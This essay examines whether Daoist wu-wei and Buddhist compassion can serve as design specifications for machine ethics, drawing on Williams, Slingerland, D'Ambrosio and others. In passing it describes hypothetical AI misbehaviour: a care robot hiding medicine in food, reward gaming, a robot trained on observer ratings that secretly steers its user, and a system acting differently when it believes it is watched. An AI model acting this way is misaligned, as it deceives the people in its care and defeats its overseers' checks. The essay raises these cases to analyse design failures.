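# Daoist wu-wei and Buddhist compassion in machine ethics, and the limits of using them as design specifications

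## The ideas and the proposal to build them into machines

Machine ethics is the study of how an artificial agent could act on moral considerations, as distinct from the ethics of the people who build and use it. Most work starts from European moral philosophy, including ideas about duties, consequences and Aristotle's virtues. A smaller group of philosophers, Buddhist scholars and AI researchers has turned to Asian traditions. They draw on the Daoist idea of wu-wei ("non-action" or "effortless action"), which means acting without forcing, contrivance or grasping desire. They also draw on Buddhist compassion and the Buddhist idea that the division between self and other is a construction. Some of these writers only want engineers to read more widely. Others want machines to have the qualities that the texts praise. An engineer would then need a design specification, which is a statement of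 what a system must do, precise enough to build it and to check whether it complies.

Damien Patrick Williams put the ideas together in 2017. He was coordinator and note-taker for eight week-long workshops on technology and consciousness held that year by SRI International, a research institute in California, and one of his talks there was on Daoism and machine consciousness. In his notes on that talk, published on his website, A Future Worth Thinking About, he describes the goal as a conscious machine that has mastered both wu-wei and "limitless compassion, or metta" (the Buddhist term for loving-kindness). Such a machine would look for outcomes in which every being involved wins, instead of making the zero-sum assumption that one side's gain is another's loss. He argues that because whole schools of non-Western thought reject that assumption, programmers will have to treat contradiction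 as "an underlying component" of the system, not just tolerate it.

The official abstract in SRI's workshop report covers only wu-wei, described as an understanding of when not to act, and ends with the question of whether a machine could understand contentment. Williams's notes go further but contain no architecture and no test. They state an ambition, and they are useful because the objections he raises are more precise than his plan.

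In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a large man into its path. Williams complains that asking Buddhist monks about such cases yields nothing of value, because the question assumes that somebody on the tracks has to die. He says another mode of reasoning would have a person jam their own body into the gears. Buddhistdoor Global similarly contrasts the trolley onlooker, who stands safely to one side, with King Sivi, who in the best-known version of an old Buddhist tale gives a hawk flesh from his own body to save a dove.

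Buddhistdoor Global reports that Xin Xiang, an undergraduate researcher whose work the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene has cited, put the footbridge case to practising monks near Lhasa and compared their answers with those of Han Chinese and Americans. The monks were far more likely to approve of pushing one person to his death to save others. (*How Would a Buddhist Monk Solve the Classic “Trolley Problem”?*, in Lion's Roar, places the monks in northern India, so the details need care.) Williams's point is that a question with two permitted answers can't register a refusal of both. But the result hardly supports his picture of Buddhist reasoning, since the monks approved of the push more readily than anyone else Xiang asked. His own alternative also leaves a person under the wheels. Any compassionate machine would face the hard problem of whether everyone can win when interests conflict,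 and his alternative doesn't solve it.

He also warns about machines that act "for someone's own good" before they have engaged with that person's life, which he calls the most egregious way for such a system to fail. In a version he posted on Technoccult in December 2017, he traces this failure to relying on abstract models of people without engaging with them in their own contexts. His remedy is a two-way golden rule, in which each side has to learn what the other would want done to them.

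### The Daoist terms

Williams's Daoist sources are two books from the last centuries before the unification of China in 221 BCE. The *Laozi*, also called the *Daodejing*, has 81 short chapters, many partly in verse. Tradition credits it to a sage called Laozi, meaning "the Old Master". Eno (2010), in *Daodejing*, thinks that no such man existed and that several authors and editors built up the text over perhaps a century. He doubts that a single consistent philosophy lies behind it. The *Zhuangzi* is a longer and funnier collection of stories and arguments. Zhuangzi, the fourth-century BCE man it is named after, probably wrote or directly inspired only the first seven of its 33 chapters, according to *Zhuangzi*, a teaching translation of those seven.

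*Dao*, meaning "way" or "path", is the central word in both books. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Daoism* entry likens it to a map. Unlike a law, which commands or forbids, a map shows which routes are open, and the traveller picks one and walks it. On this reading, the Daoists cared about know-how and hardly at all about the true beliefs and binding duties central to Western ethics.

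*Ziran* literally means "self-so", or what is so of itself. In chapter 25 of the *Laozi* it describes the way, which takes nothing else as its model. Chapter 17 applies it to government under the best rulers, when the work gets done and the people say that it came about of itself. The word covers civilisation as well as wilderness, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the *Laozi* points out, the book includes kings and families among natural things.

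Wu-wei is ziran put into practice. The same entry says that it does not mean total inaction. In the *Laozi*, its opposite is action driven by self-serving desire, and the usual examples are a ruler's wars, cruel punishments and heavy taxes. In Chapter 3, by contrast, a ruler who stops prizing rare goods gives nobody a reason to steal them. The chapter ends, in Ivanhoe's translation in *Daodejing*, with "Sages enact nonaction and everything becomes well ordered."

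The sage in chapter 3 also keeps the people without knowledge and without desire, and chapter 65 advises the ruler to leave them ignorant. Commentators have found gentler readings, though the encyclopedia entry concedes that the advice may have been meant literally. An engineer who followed chapter 3 literally would build a machine that manages what people know and want so that they stay content, which is very close to the failure that Williams fears most.

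The best-known example of wu-wei in the *Zhuangzi* is Cook Ding, a butcher who carves an ox in perfect rhythm. He explains that he no longer looks with his eyes but follows the animal's natural makeup. He has used the same knife for nineteen years, while a good cook, who cuts, needs a new one every year and a mediocre cook, who hacks, needs one every month. Schneider, in *Wu-Wei*, reads the story as a picture of acting without desire, in which Ding does what the situation calls for and no wish of his own gets in the way.

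Many English-speaking scholars treat this kind of skilled spontaneity as Zhuangzi's ideal. Eric Schwitzgebel disagrees in *The Unskilled Zhuangzi*. He finds that the first seven chapters of the *Zhuangzi* criticise skill at least as often as they celebrate it, and suggests that the hero of the passage might be the knife, which lasts because it is passive. The dispute matters for design because taking the cook as the model calls for a highly trained system, while taking the knife calls for one that mostly yields.

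Translations of wu-wei also differ. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Daoist Philosophy* translates it as "effortless action", Eno as "non-striving", and Schneider as "acting without desire". A machine that acts smoothly, and so without effort, could still pursue a goal relentlessly. Eno adds that the *Laozi* is extremely vague about practical advice, and that a reader who tries to live by it for an hour will soon want a teacher or some rules.

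### The Buddhist terms

Williams writes as if compassion and mettā were the same. The Pāli texts, the scriptures of the Theravāda Buddhism of Sri Lanka and Southeast Asia, list them as two of four separate attitudes, known as the immeasurables because a practitioner learns to extend them to all beings without limit. Mettā is the wish that beings be happy. Karuṇā, compassion, is the wish that they be free from suffering. Muditā is gladness at their good fortune, and upekkhā, equanimity, is impartial regard for them all.

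Buddhaghosa, who wrote the standard Theravāda manual, the *Visuddhimagga*, in the fifth century CE, illustrates all four attitudes with a mother and her sons. She wants the small one to grow up (mettā), the sick one to get well (karuṇā), and the youthful one to go on enjoying his youth (muditā), and she does not worry about the one who is busy with his own affairs (upekkhā). Enthusiasts for compassionate machines tend to leave out equanimity, the attitude nearest to wu-wei. Buddhaghosa also warns that indifference arising from ignorance can be mistaken for equanimity. An outside observer sees the same inaction whether a machine has wisely left someone alone or failed to detect them.

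The manual contains something like a trolley problem. A monk is sitting with a friend, a stranger and an enemy when bandits arrive and demand one of the four to kill. If he thinks "take this one", his loving-kindness still has barriers in it. The same is true if he thinks "take me", because he wishes harm to himself and good only to the others. The barriers are down when he sees nobody he would hand over. This passage gives good textual support to Williams's claim that a Buddhist might refuse the terms of the question, but none to the heroic leap into the gears. However, it describes a test of the monk's state of mind and leaves open what he should do about the bandits.

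Williams defines mettā as extending to people the kindness they need and want, in exactly the way they need and want it. The classical practice trains the practitioner's attitude, and a person can complete it alone. Williams's version sets a standard of conduct towards particular people. This difference matters for building machines because those people could say whether a machine has met the standard.

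Mahāyāna Buddhism, the family of schools that spread through Tibet and East Asia, adds the bodhisattva vow. A bodhisattva aims at full awakening for the sake of all beings, and the vow is the formal resolve to do so, however long it takes. Its most famous expression comes at the end of the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, a poem by the eighth-century Indian monk Śāntideva, who wishes to stay for as long as space and beings last and drive away the world's misery. Earlier in the poem he wishes to be medicine for the sick and a boat or a bridge for travellers. No one could expect to complete the vow, and it includes beings who are hostile or far away.

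Emptiness is the Mahāyāna claim that nothing has a fixed essence of its own, since everything depends on other things. It does not mean that nothing exists. Nāgārjuna, who lived in India around the second century CE, argues for it case by case in his *Mūlamadhyamakakārikā*. One chapter considers fire and fuel. If fire were the same as its fuel, what burns and what is burned would be one thing. If fire were wholly separate from its fuel, it could burn without any. Neither is the case, so he concludes that fire and fuel have no independent natures and that each is what it is only in relation to the other. In a later chapter he identifies emptiness with this dependence.

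This idea leads readily to non-duality, the claim that divisions such as self and other are constructed and not ultimate. Nāgārjuna applies it most boldly when he states that there is not the slightest difference between saṃsāra, the round of suffering and rebirth, and nirvāṇa, release from it. Non-duality matters to compassion because a person who sees the division between "my pain" and "your pain" as constructed has one less reason to attend only to their own.

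Williams's notes could lead a reader to confuse non-duality with accepting contradictions. Non-duality is the view that two things are not ultimately separate, which does not imply that a statement and its negation are both true. An outcome in which everyone wins involves no contradiction either. Williams may only mean that a machine must handle conflicting demands from different people, which is an ordinary problem of conflicting information, or he may want a logic that tolerates contradictions. The encyclopedia entry on Daoism finds it plausible to link Daoism with modern logics of that sort, but denies that Daoism is itself contradictory. A separate technical literature covers how a system could reason from contradictory premises.

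### What machine ethics asks for

An engineer who wants to build these ideas into a machine has roughly three options, and real systems often combine them. For example, a household robot might look after an old man who refuses his evening pill.

The engineer can write explicit rules, such as one that forbids the robot to give medicine without consent. A program checks each possible action against the rules and discards any that break one. Rules are easy to inspect, and if the system is simple enough, a mathematician can prove that it will obey them. But rules can fail in cases nobody foresaw, such as when a man refuses medicine because he is delirious. Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, a speaker at the SRI workshops, used this approach with an Indian tradition. He presented an agent called Cogito, whose formal logic drew on Advaita, the non-dual school of Hindu philosophy. He used it to extend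 earlier formal versions of the doctrine of double effect, the principle that a harm one foresees but does not intend can sometimes be permissible.

Or the engineer can give the robot an objective to maximise. A function U assigns a number to every outcome, and the robot picks the action a with the highest expected value:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the robot does a, and the sum runs over all outcomes. This form can handle unforeseen cases because the robot can score any outcome it can predict. The danger is that U may leave out something that matters. If U measures only the man's health, hiding the pill in his soup may well score highest, and the robot will then hide it. Mettā does not fully specify U, though it seems a natural candidate for an objective because it is a wish about how beings fare. U needs weights for comparing one being's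 happiness with another's, and a wish that all beings be happy does not provide them.

The remaining option is to train the robot on examples, or on people's ratings of its behaviour, until it acquires dispositions, meaning stable tendencies to respond in certain ways, without anyone writing them down as rules. Today's language models get much of their behaviour this way. At the SRI workshops, the philosopher John Sullins discussed the problem of artificial phronesis, a machine counterpart of what Aristotle called practical wisdom. He also cited the standard cautionary example of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned antisocial sentiments from the internet when its makers left it to learn freely. If Cook Ding has a counterpart anywhere in engineering, it is here, because he practised for years and does not work from a rulebook. An inspector can't check a disposition by reading it, as they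 could a written rule. Testers can only observe the robot in many situations, and it may later face one they did not try.

### Three uses of a tradition

People may use Daoism or Buddhism in quite different ways in machine ethics, and Williams uses them in several ways within a page. When he describes a master of wu-wei and mettā, he uses the tradition as a model for the machine. Susan Kaiser-Greenland's talk at SRI the same week was subtitled "How to Build an Enlightened Robot", but its official summary is mostly about how people meditate.

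Williams also says that these philosophies would let programmers and designers think outside zero-sum assumptions and the habit of treating one kind of human mind as the default. Used this way, the tradition guides the makers and need not be built into the machine. The AI scientist Steve Omohundro made a similar point when he told the Buddhist magazine Tricycle that technologists and capitalists should not make the decisions about AI on their own, and that a spiritual and psychological perspective was missing. He was in conversation with Nikki Mirghafori, an AI scientist and meditation teacher.

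The complaint about the trolley problem is a criticism of the project, or at least of one common way of pursuing it, and would stand even if nobody ever built a compassionate robot. Hershock (2020), in *The Intelligence Revolution and the New Attention Economy*, uses Buddhist ideas to make a broader criticism. He argues that long before machines wake up and start to serve their own interests, humanity will face an "ethical singularity", a point at which evaluating our systems of values becomes infinitely important. On his account, people have to change how they are present to one another, and no property of a machine will do that for them.

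Each use needs different evidence. Someone who proposes a model for the machine should build it, or at least describe it well enough for others to build, and then test how it behaves. Guidance for makers requires a study of whether those who read the *Zhuangzi* or took up meditation built anything different afterwards. A criticism needs only a good argument, and it can be right about the trolley problem even if nobody can build an enlightened robot.

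Of the three, only the model for the machine needs a design specification, and Williams's own account of mettā (loving-kindness) makes it the hardest to supply. He says that mettā requires engagement with each individual and "cannot solely rely on any one abstracted model", but a specification is an abstracted model. If he is right, an engineer could at most instruct the machine to find out what each person needs and include some way to check whether it did.

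## Wu-wei as a model for when and how a machine acts

The classical texts support at least three readings of wu-wei: non-interference, skilled response without deliberation, and action without selfish desire. A machine that satisfied any one of these could fail the other two, so they need different designs. Wu-wei looks easier to specify than mettā because an engineer who can't say what each person needs can still tell a machine to do less, but that instruction addresses only the first reading.

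### Non-interference

The *Laozi* has the best-known passages on leaving things alone. In chapter 37, the way takes no action yet leaves nothing undone, and if rulers could hold to it, everything would transform by itself. Chapter 57 gives reasons for this restraint. In the translation used in *A Daoist-Inspired Critique of AI's Promises* (D'Ambrosio, 2025), people grow poorer as prohibitions multiply, and robbers become more common as laws become more conspicuous. When the sage does "not act-for", the people transform, thrive and simplify their lives on their own.

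An engineer could turn this into a penalty on side effects. AI safety researchers have proposed such penalties for a reason of their own, which is that nobody can list in advance everything that a machine should avoid breaking. In the simplest version, the machine scores each possible action and takes the one with the highest score:

score = benefit − λ × disturbance

Benefit is the good that the action does. Disturbance is how much the action changes the world compared with what would have happened if the machine had done nothing. The engineer chooses λ (lambda), which sets how much disturbance counts.

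Suppose that the old man with the household robot keeps mislaying his pills. The robot could reorganise his kitchen and lock all his medicines in one cupboard, which does a lot of good (benefit 5) but changes a lot (disturbance 4). It could put tonight's pill next to his cup (benefit 3, disturbance 1). Or it could do nothing, which counts as 0 on both. With these invented numbers, the scores are:

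| Action | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorganise the kitchen | 5 | 1 | −11 |
| Put out tonight's pill | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot reorganises the kitchen when the penalty weight λ is below 2/3, puts out the pill when λ is between 2/3 and 3, and does nothing when λ is above 3. The same formula can therefore produce an intrusive robot, a tactful one or a useless one, and the *Laozi* gives the engineer no basis for choosing λ or for measuring disturbance. Measuring disturbance is difficult because one locked cupboard may matter more to the old man than forty rearranged plates.

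The sage also reasons differently from the engineer, whose formula penalizes interference. He claims that interference doesn't work and that people do better without it. If he is right, the benefit estimates in the example are wrong. Perhaps the old man, left alone, would work out a routine worth 6. Doing nothing would then score highest even at λ = 0, and the engineer would need a better forecast, not a penalty. Whether people do better when left alone is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a healthy adult and a delirious patient.

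D'Ambrosio's account of prediction helps explain why such forecasts are hard to make. He points out that when Netflix recommends the film *Emma*, its algorithm predicts that a viewer will click on it if shown it, but not whether the viewer would have found it unaided. He gives a darker example from Sarah Brayne's research on predictive policing. Officers go where the software sends them, look for crime there and find it, and their records then feed the software. A system that always acts collects little evidence about what happens when it doesn't act, and the disturbance term depends on that evidence. The meaning of "doing nothing" can also change over time. If the robot has put out the pill every evening for a year, the old man relies on it, and an evening of inaction becomes a serious disturbance.

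Cook Ding, the butcher whose knife stays sharp for nineteen years, doesn't fit the formula. Taking apart a whole ox is a large disturbance, so with a high enough λ he would leave it intact. A low λ would let him cut, but if disturbance counts only changes to the ox, the formula gives him the same score as the mediocre cook who hacks his ox to pieces, even though the story is about the difference between them.

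Wu-wei is not the same as low impact, for rulers as well as butchers. *Effortless Action* (Slingerland, 2000) cites the sage-king Shun from the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius. Shun does little more than make himself reverent and face south, the proper ritual position for a ruler, yet he brings order to the world.

An engineer might try to fix the formula by penalising force instead of change, so that the robot loses points whenever it meets resistance. Ding would score well, since his knife never touches a ligament or tendon. But a robot that hides the pill in the old man's soup would also score well, because deception avoids resistance too.

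### Skilled response without deliberation

As Slingerland reads the story, Ding's spirit has taken control of his actions from his mind and guides the knife through the hollows and openings in the ox. This suggests a system that has practised until it can respond rightly without working out how.

If acting without deliberation were enough for wu-wei, a thermostat would have it, and so would much of today's AI. A neural network that labels photographs multiplies and adds numbers through many layers until it produces a word such as "cat". It doesn't list options or struggle against temptation. Some language models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, but they produce each piece of the chain by the same kind of calculation.

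Slingerland says that wu-wei actions demand more concentration and allow more flexibility than habitual ones, and that they are not automatic or unconscious. A person in wu-wei may even stop to weigh options, as long as they remain at ease while doing so. Ding does something like this in the story. When he reaches a complicated joint, he sizes up the difficulty, warns himself to be careful and moves the knife very slowly. An engineer who took him as a model would want a system that detects hard cases and slows down, which is a more useful requirement than speed or smoothness.

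Slingerland holds that wu-wei properly refers to the state of mind of the person acting, which makes it awkward to use in a design specification. Testers can observe what a machine does and inspect the numbers inside it, but there is no agreed test for whether it has a state of mind, let alone one of ease. Slingerland adds that in people this ease is visible in how they carry themselves, but a designer can make a robot move gracefully without giving it any inner ease.

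Other parts of his account are easier to check. Testers could measure flexibility by giving the machine unfamiliar cases, much as an ox with unusual anatomy would test Ding. They could also check its range, because Slingerland thinks skill in a single craft is a misleading comparison for wu-wei. He notes that a skilled pianist may still be an atrocious human being, whereas wu-wei is the skill of living well in everything one does. The lord who watches Ding at work says he has learned from it how to care for life. A machine that is superb at one task may therefore still lack wu-wei, as the pianist may. A general-purpose assistant has more of the required range, but it would have to behave well across all of it.

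The hardest condition to transfer to a machine is that the action must accord with the Way. Slingerland insists that early Confucians and Daoists alike believed in a real cosmic order, from which the world had strayed since a past golden age, and that wu-wei makes no sense without it. He criticises Eno and Chad Hansen for reducing that order to human convention. If the order is conventional, a network trained on an immense record of human behaviour might fit it rather well. But on Slingerland's reading, that record comes mostly from people who had strayed from the Way, so a network that imitated them perfectly would also fail to accord with it.

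An engineer could drop the cosmic order and keep the psychology. The result would be close to "flow", the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for complete and easy absorption in a task. Slingerland accepts that flow feels like wu-wei, but he says it brings problems of relativism that the early Chinese thinkers didn't have. Because flow doesn't require a good aim, a burglar can be in flow, and a system built on this model could be very good at keeping people awake at night looking at their phones.

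### Action without selfish desire

In chapter 38 of the *Laozi*, the person of highest virtue takes no action and "holds nothing in regard". The person of highest ritual propriety, several stages lower, acts and, when people fail to respond, rolls up his sleeves and forces them. Slingerland explains that once people value something they have a motive to pursue it, and that for Laozi this is the beginning of disorder. This is why wu-wei appears beside other negative slogans such as *wuyu*, "no-desires". In chapter 57, the sage also says that he has no desires and that the people therefore live simply.

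A machine on this pattern would have no interests of its own to protect. It wouldn't resist being switched off or seek money, influence or praise. If the old man refused his pill, it wouldn't try to force him to take it. Schneider already reads Cook Ding as acting without self-interest, and on that reading Cook Ding is still free to take the whole ox apart.

Engineers usually give a machine an objective to maximise, and this can go wrong even if the machine isn't selfish. The man of propriety in chapter 38 of the Daodejing isn't obviously selfish either, since he uses force on behalf of the rites. D'Ambrosio retells a story from the economist Joshua Gans, who gave his daughter a piece of candy every time she helped her little brother use the toilet. She soon found that she got more candy if she made her brother drink more water. A machine with no desire for candy could find the same loophole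 if its score rose whenever the brother used the toilet. Removing selfish desire from a machine therefore doesn't stop it from relentlessly pursuing an assigned goal.

A story in chapter 4 of the *Zhuangzi* comes closer to what a designer needs. Yan Hui, a disciple of Confucius, is eager to visit a despotic ruler and reform him. Confucius, who speaks for Zhuangzi here, tells him to "fast" his mind first, which means giving up his fixed ideas of right and wrong, and then to act according to how the ruler responds: "If he listens, then sing; if not, keep still." This would be good guidance for a machine that gives advice, because it makes the decision to speak depend on the listener and removes the motive to win. But the machine still has to judge whether somebody is listening, and the story offers no remedy for the despot's subjects if he isn't.

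D'Ambrosio's own suggestion for designers starts from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal for a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. The machine begins uncertain about what those preferences are and learns about them from human behaviour. D'Ambrosio would like the uncertainty to last, which could affect whether a robot asks before it acts. Suppose that giving the old man a pill he wants is worth 1, giving him one he doesn't want is worth −4, and asking first subtracts 0.1 because questions are tiresome. If the robot is 90 per cent sure that he wants the pill, handing it over without asking has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5. Asking first is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the robot asks. At 99 per cent, handing it over is worth 0.95 and asking is worth 0.89, so the robot stops asking.

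An engineer could follow D'Ambrosio by never letting the robot become more than 95 per cent sure of what anyone wants. With these numbers, it would keep asking for ever, even if the man had said yes every evening for ten years. That may be acceptable in a machine that never presumes. But the robot would still have an objective, and would only be more hesitant to pursue it. D'Ambrosio also suggests that a machine might "enhance" people's preferences instead of satisfying them as fully as possible. He doesn't explain how, and a machine that tried to improve what people want would resemble the ruler in chapter 3 of the *Laozi*, who manages his subjects' desires.

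### Trying not to try

Even a human student of wu-wei faces a problem in learning it. Slingerland, in *The Paradox of Wu-Wei*, observes that the early Chinese thinkers all want their readers to be spontaneous, and that none of them think their readers already are. The readers therefore have to try, but trying to be effortless takes effort, which seems bound to spoil the result.

The philosopher David Nivison found a similar paradox in the early Confucian idea of *de*. Usually translated as "virtue", *de* is a kind of moral charisma that draws people to whoever has it. On Nivison's account, a person can acquire it only by not consciously trying to. For example, someone who gives to a beggar while admiring their own generosity has not been fully generous.

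Slingerland sorts the ancient replies into two camps. He places Mencius, a Confucian of the fourth century BCE, with Laozi and Zhuangzi, who think people already have what they need and should let it out. Mencius compares moral joy to hearing music, when the feet and hands start moving by themselves. Xunzi, a later Confucian, also writes about dancing, but his dancers have drilled until they make no awkward movements. He thinks people start with no moral resources and achieve ease after long training in forms they learn from outside.

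Neither reply satisfies Slingerland. If people are already good, Mencius and the Daoists have to explain why people don't behave well, and in practice these thinkers all recommend some kind of discipline. If people have no moral resources, Xunzi has to explain how the ancient sage-kings, who were also people, invented morality.

The most natural modern reply is that trying and not trying happen at different times. A pianist practises scales for years and then plays without thinking about her fingers. This works for piano playing, where the motive for practising doesn't affect whether the notes are right, but less well for virtue, where the motive is part of what makes the act good. A man who practises kindness to gain influence may become very good at acting kindly without being kind.

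A trained network seems to escape the paradox because the engineers do the trying and the network does the acting. The engineers choose a target, and a training algorithm compares the network's outputs with it and adjusts millions of numbers to reduce the error. The network doesn't have to try to be effortless, and there is no need to suppose that it makes any effort. It is also an ideal case for Xunzi's approach, because it starts from random numbers, with no bad habits to overcome, and everything it can do comes from the training.

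Nivison's version is harder to avoid. Suppose trainers want an unobtrusive robot and reward it whenever observers rate it as unobtrusive. Observers can only mark down interference they notice, so the training will favour a robot that secretly steers the old man as much as one that leaves him alone. Chapter 38 of the *Laozi* describes a similar failure, in which the lowest virtue "never lets go of virtue" and so has none. The network may not have tried to do anything, but it has learned the appearance of wu-wei because that is what the training rewarded.

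If a machine can also represent that somebody is scoring it, and can plan around that, then the machine itself is trying again, much like the man who is kind for the sake of influence. Smooth behaviour doesn't rule this out. An engineer would get better evidence by comparing how the machine behaves when it has reason to think someone is watching with how it behaves when it has reason to think nobody is.

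### The well-sweep and the machine heart

The *Zhuangzi* also contains a story about a machine. Zigong, another disciple of Confucius, meets a gardener carrying water to his plants by hand and recommends a well-sweep, a lever that lifts water with far less work. The gardener angrily refuses to use one. He says that machines (*jixie*) lead to scheming behaviour (*jishi*), which leads to a scheming mind (*jixin*) that can't align itself with the Way (Chinese terms from Capra 2026, *Daoism, Heidegger, and AI*). *Jixin* can also mean "machine heart". *Ji* originally referred to a trigger mechanism, as on a crossbow, and Capra notes that its compounds suggest both cunning and a process that keeps going without anyone's help.

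Neither Capra nor D'Ambrosio concludes from the gardener's story that Daoists should avoid machines. D'Ambrosio thinks the gardener fears becoming mechanical himself. He might begin to calculate how much water he could pump, how many extra plants he could grow and how much money he could make. He may also simply like carrying buckets. Capra finds a similar attitude in chapter 80 of the *Laozi*, where the people of a small state own boats, carriages and weapons but leave them unused, though they could use them if they had to.

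The gardener story comes from chapter 12 of the *Zhuangzi*, outside the seven chapters that scholars connect most closely with Zhuangzi himself. When Zigong reports the meeting, Confucius calls the gardener a bogus practitioner who attends to what is inside and neglects what is outside. Readers disagree about whether the chapter's author shares this opinion.

On any of these readings, the gardener is worried about what the well-sweep does to the heart of the person who uses it, and he gives no advice on building a better one. His complaint would apply just as much to a gentle, unobtrusive robot if living with it led the old man to think of his evenings as a series of tasks to complete. A designer could take the complaint seriously by studying how users change over months or years, which testing the machine alone would not reveal.

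Other Daoist stories are more favorable to artificial things. A woodworker in the *Zhuangzi* carves bellstands so well that his natural ability seems to meet the natural potential of the wood. In the *Liezi*, also a Daoist book, a craftsman shows King Mu an automaton that sings and dances. When it winks at the king's concubines, the king orders an execution. The terrified craftsman takes the automaton apart to prove that it is only leather, wood, glue and paint, which delights the king. Capra concludes that the line between natural and artificial depends on one's point of view, since silicon and electricity are natural too. Urbanomic's *Machine Decision Is Not Final* likewise raises the possibility that a constantly changing Dao is entirely consistent with the evolution of machines.

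This removes the objection that nothing artificial could be *ziran*, or "self-so", but it does little to support building a Daoist machine. If natural ingredients were enough to make a thing's behaviour self-so, the wars and harsh punishments in the *Laozi* would qualify too, because the rulers who impose them are made of natural ingredients.

### Machines that cannot dim themselves

Robin Wang has put the question about machines most directly. *Can a Machine Flow Like Dao?* (Wang, 2021) sets out to bring ancient Daoist philosophy into a conversation about the challenges of technology, now that AI is part of everyday life. In a line that Capra quotes, Wang warns that people can misuse technology in ways that push them far from their inborn nature. Like the story of the well-sweep, this warning is about what happens to people. The same concern runs through *Intelligence and Wisdom*, the collection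 in which the chapter appeared. Its editor, Song (2021), describes the risks of new technology as an opportunity for humanity to examine itself.

*The Bright Machine and the Dim Human* (Wang, 2026) begins with a line from chapter 41 of the *Laozi*, "The bright Dao appears dim." Wang argues that AI systems reduce uncertainty and remove ambiguity, and that the brighter they are in this sense, the better they perform. In Wang's view, machines "cannot choose to dim themselves", whereas people can hesitate, leave a meaning open, or withhold an explanation that would do harm.

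This is too strong as a claim about behaviour. Engineers can build a classifier that gives no answer when its confidence falls below a threshold, and they can train a language model to say that it doesn't know or to ask a question instead of answering. Wang could reply that such a machine hasn't chosen anything, because its makers set the threshold. That would be fair, but it shifts the argument from what machines do to whether they choose, and a designer who only wants a machine to hold back at the right moments doesn't need it to choose.

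D'Ambrosio has a more general objection. He argues that every ethical theory, whether it focuses on duties, consequences, virtues or care, picks out some features of a situation as the ones that count. AI does this too, so he says that "AI itself is an ethic". In his view, it can only treat the world as a complicated mathematical problem, whatever virtues its makers try to add. He reads Daoist texts as accepting that people need categories but advising them to hold those categories loosely. He points out that the giant bird at the beginning of the *Zhuangzi* flies far higher than the little bird that laughs at it, but sees little more than blue sky because its wider view loses the details.

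The argument is strongest against systems that reduce a person to a number, such as software that suggests criminal sentences. It is weaker against language models, which run on arithmetic but can say that a remark is ambiguous and offer several interpretations. D'Ambrosio would need a separate argument to show that calculation makes a system's categories narrow or rigid. His main purpose is to change attitudes. Apart from brief remarks on Russell, he asks people to be less confident about prediction and control, and to consider where they want to use AI before they worry about making it fairer.

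Capra also writes for people who use AI. His example is *Hypnocracy*, a 2025 bestseller attributed to Jianwei Xun, a Chinese philosopher who turned out not to exist. A group led by the Italian publisher Andrea Colamedici had produced the text with AI to demonstrate the book's thesis about manipulated reality. Capra treats this as a playful use of technology that steps back from narrow usefulness, and compares it with wu-wei and with Martin Heidegger's idea of "releasement". Any wu-wei here belongs to the people who ran the experiment, and Capra doesn't suggest that the language model had any.

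### Interfaces and classrooms

Two other works from 2026 apply Daoism to particular kinds of design and teaching. In *Toward Pluralizing Reflection in HCI through Daoism*, Zhu, Mah and Cho (2026) discuss technology that helps people reflect on their lives. (HCI is human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers.) They argue that most such technology treats reflection as a private mental exercise in self-improvement, often based on personal data. They cite research in which weight-loss apps that displayed isolated figures, such as calories consumed, made disordered eating worse.

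To find an alternative, they read Daoist texts and interviewed 18 Daoist priests, scholars and practitioners about reflection in everyday life. They arrived at three dimensions (stillness, resonance and emergence) and recommend that designers think of people as "reflecting-with" others and their surroundings. The interviews are good evidence of how these 18 people understand their own practice. A researcher would have to build an interface based on these dimensions and compare it with an ordinary app to find out whether it helps anyone else. Even if it did help, the user would become still, while the software could remain constantly active in the background.

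Xie (2026), in *Alternative AI Philosophy*, bases advice for teachers and students on chapter 48 of the *Laozi*, in which the student of learning gains something every day and the student of the way loses something every day, until only non-action remains. Xie takes this as a picture of learning to understand reality rather than to gain social standing, and proposes the *zhenren*, or "genuine person", as a figure for learners to follow. Slingerland reads the same lines as an attack on Confucians and their devotion to study, which makes the chapter an odd basis for advice about education.

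Xie writes at one point that educators, learners, institutions and "AI itself" should each fulfil the role proper to their nature. To follow this advice, an engineer would have to know what the nature of an AI system is. A tree grows in its own way without a gardener, but people decide what an AI system is for and train it accordingly, so telling it to be true to its nature comes close to telling it to do whatever its makers intended.

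Xie also draws a parallel between the Dao, which no analysis can fully grasp, and AI systems that even their developers can't fully explain. Xie suggests accepting the limits of our understanding of both instead of forcing everything to be transparent. D'Ambrosio agrees that some of this opacity is unavoidable, but he still wants more openness about training data and about how people use the systems. This difference matters for household robots, because the old man's family will want to know why the robot didn't call a doctor, even if reverence is the right attitude to the Dao.

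## Compassion as the aim of an artificial agent

Wu-wei, on any reading, concerns how and when a machine acts but does not specify its purpose. A few writers have proposed compassion as that purpose, but they are a minority even among Buddhists interested in AI. Travagnin (2026) observes in *Should Buddhists Understand AI as "Upāya" or "Kalyāṇamitra"?* that Buddhists mostly use AI for study and spiritual practice, and that far less effort has gone into shaping AI itself along Buddhist lines.

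James Hughes, a sociologist and bioethicist who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), set out an early version of this idea in a book chapter, "Compassionate AI and Selfless Robots". He thinks that Buddhist psychology and cosmology should inform the design of artificial beings. According to IEET's *Buddhism and Robot Ethics* (2015), which introduces a discussion of the chapter, he also thinks it unethical to create self-aware machine minds designed only to satisfy human needs. On his view, therefore, people owe compassion to machines and might also want it from them. Buddhistdoor Global's *The Dharmic Conundrum of AI* draws on the chapter for its ideal of a superintelligence that shares "intersubjective empathy" with human beings about their existential plight.

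A machine can share someone's suffering only if it can itself suffer. For the household robot to feel with the old man in its care, it would need something to lose. Its makers would then have created another suffering being and put it to work fetching pills, which is close to what Hughes objects to. They could avoid this by building a robot that detects distress and responds to it without feeling anything, but then the word "compassion" would describe only its behaviour.

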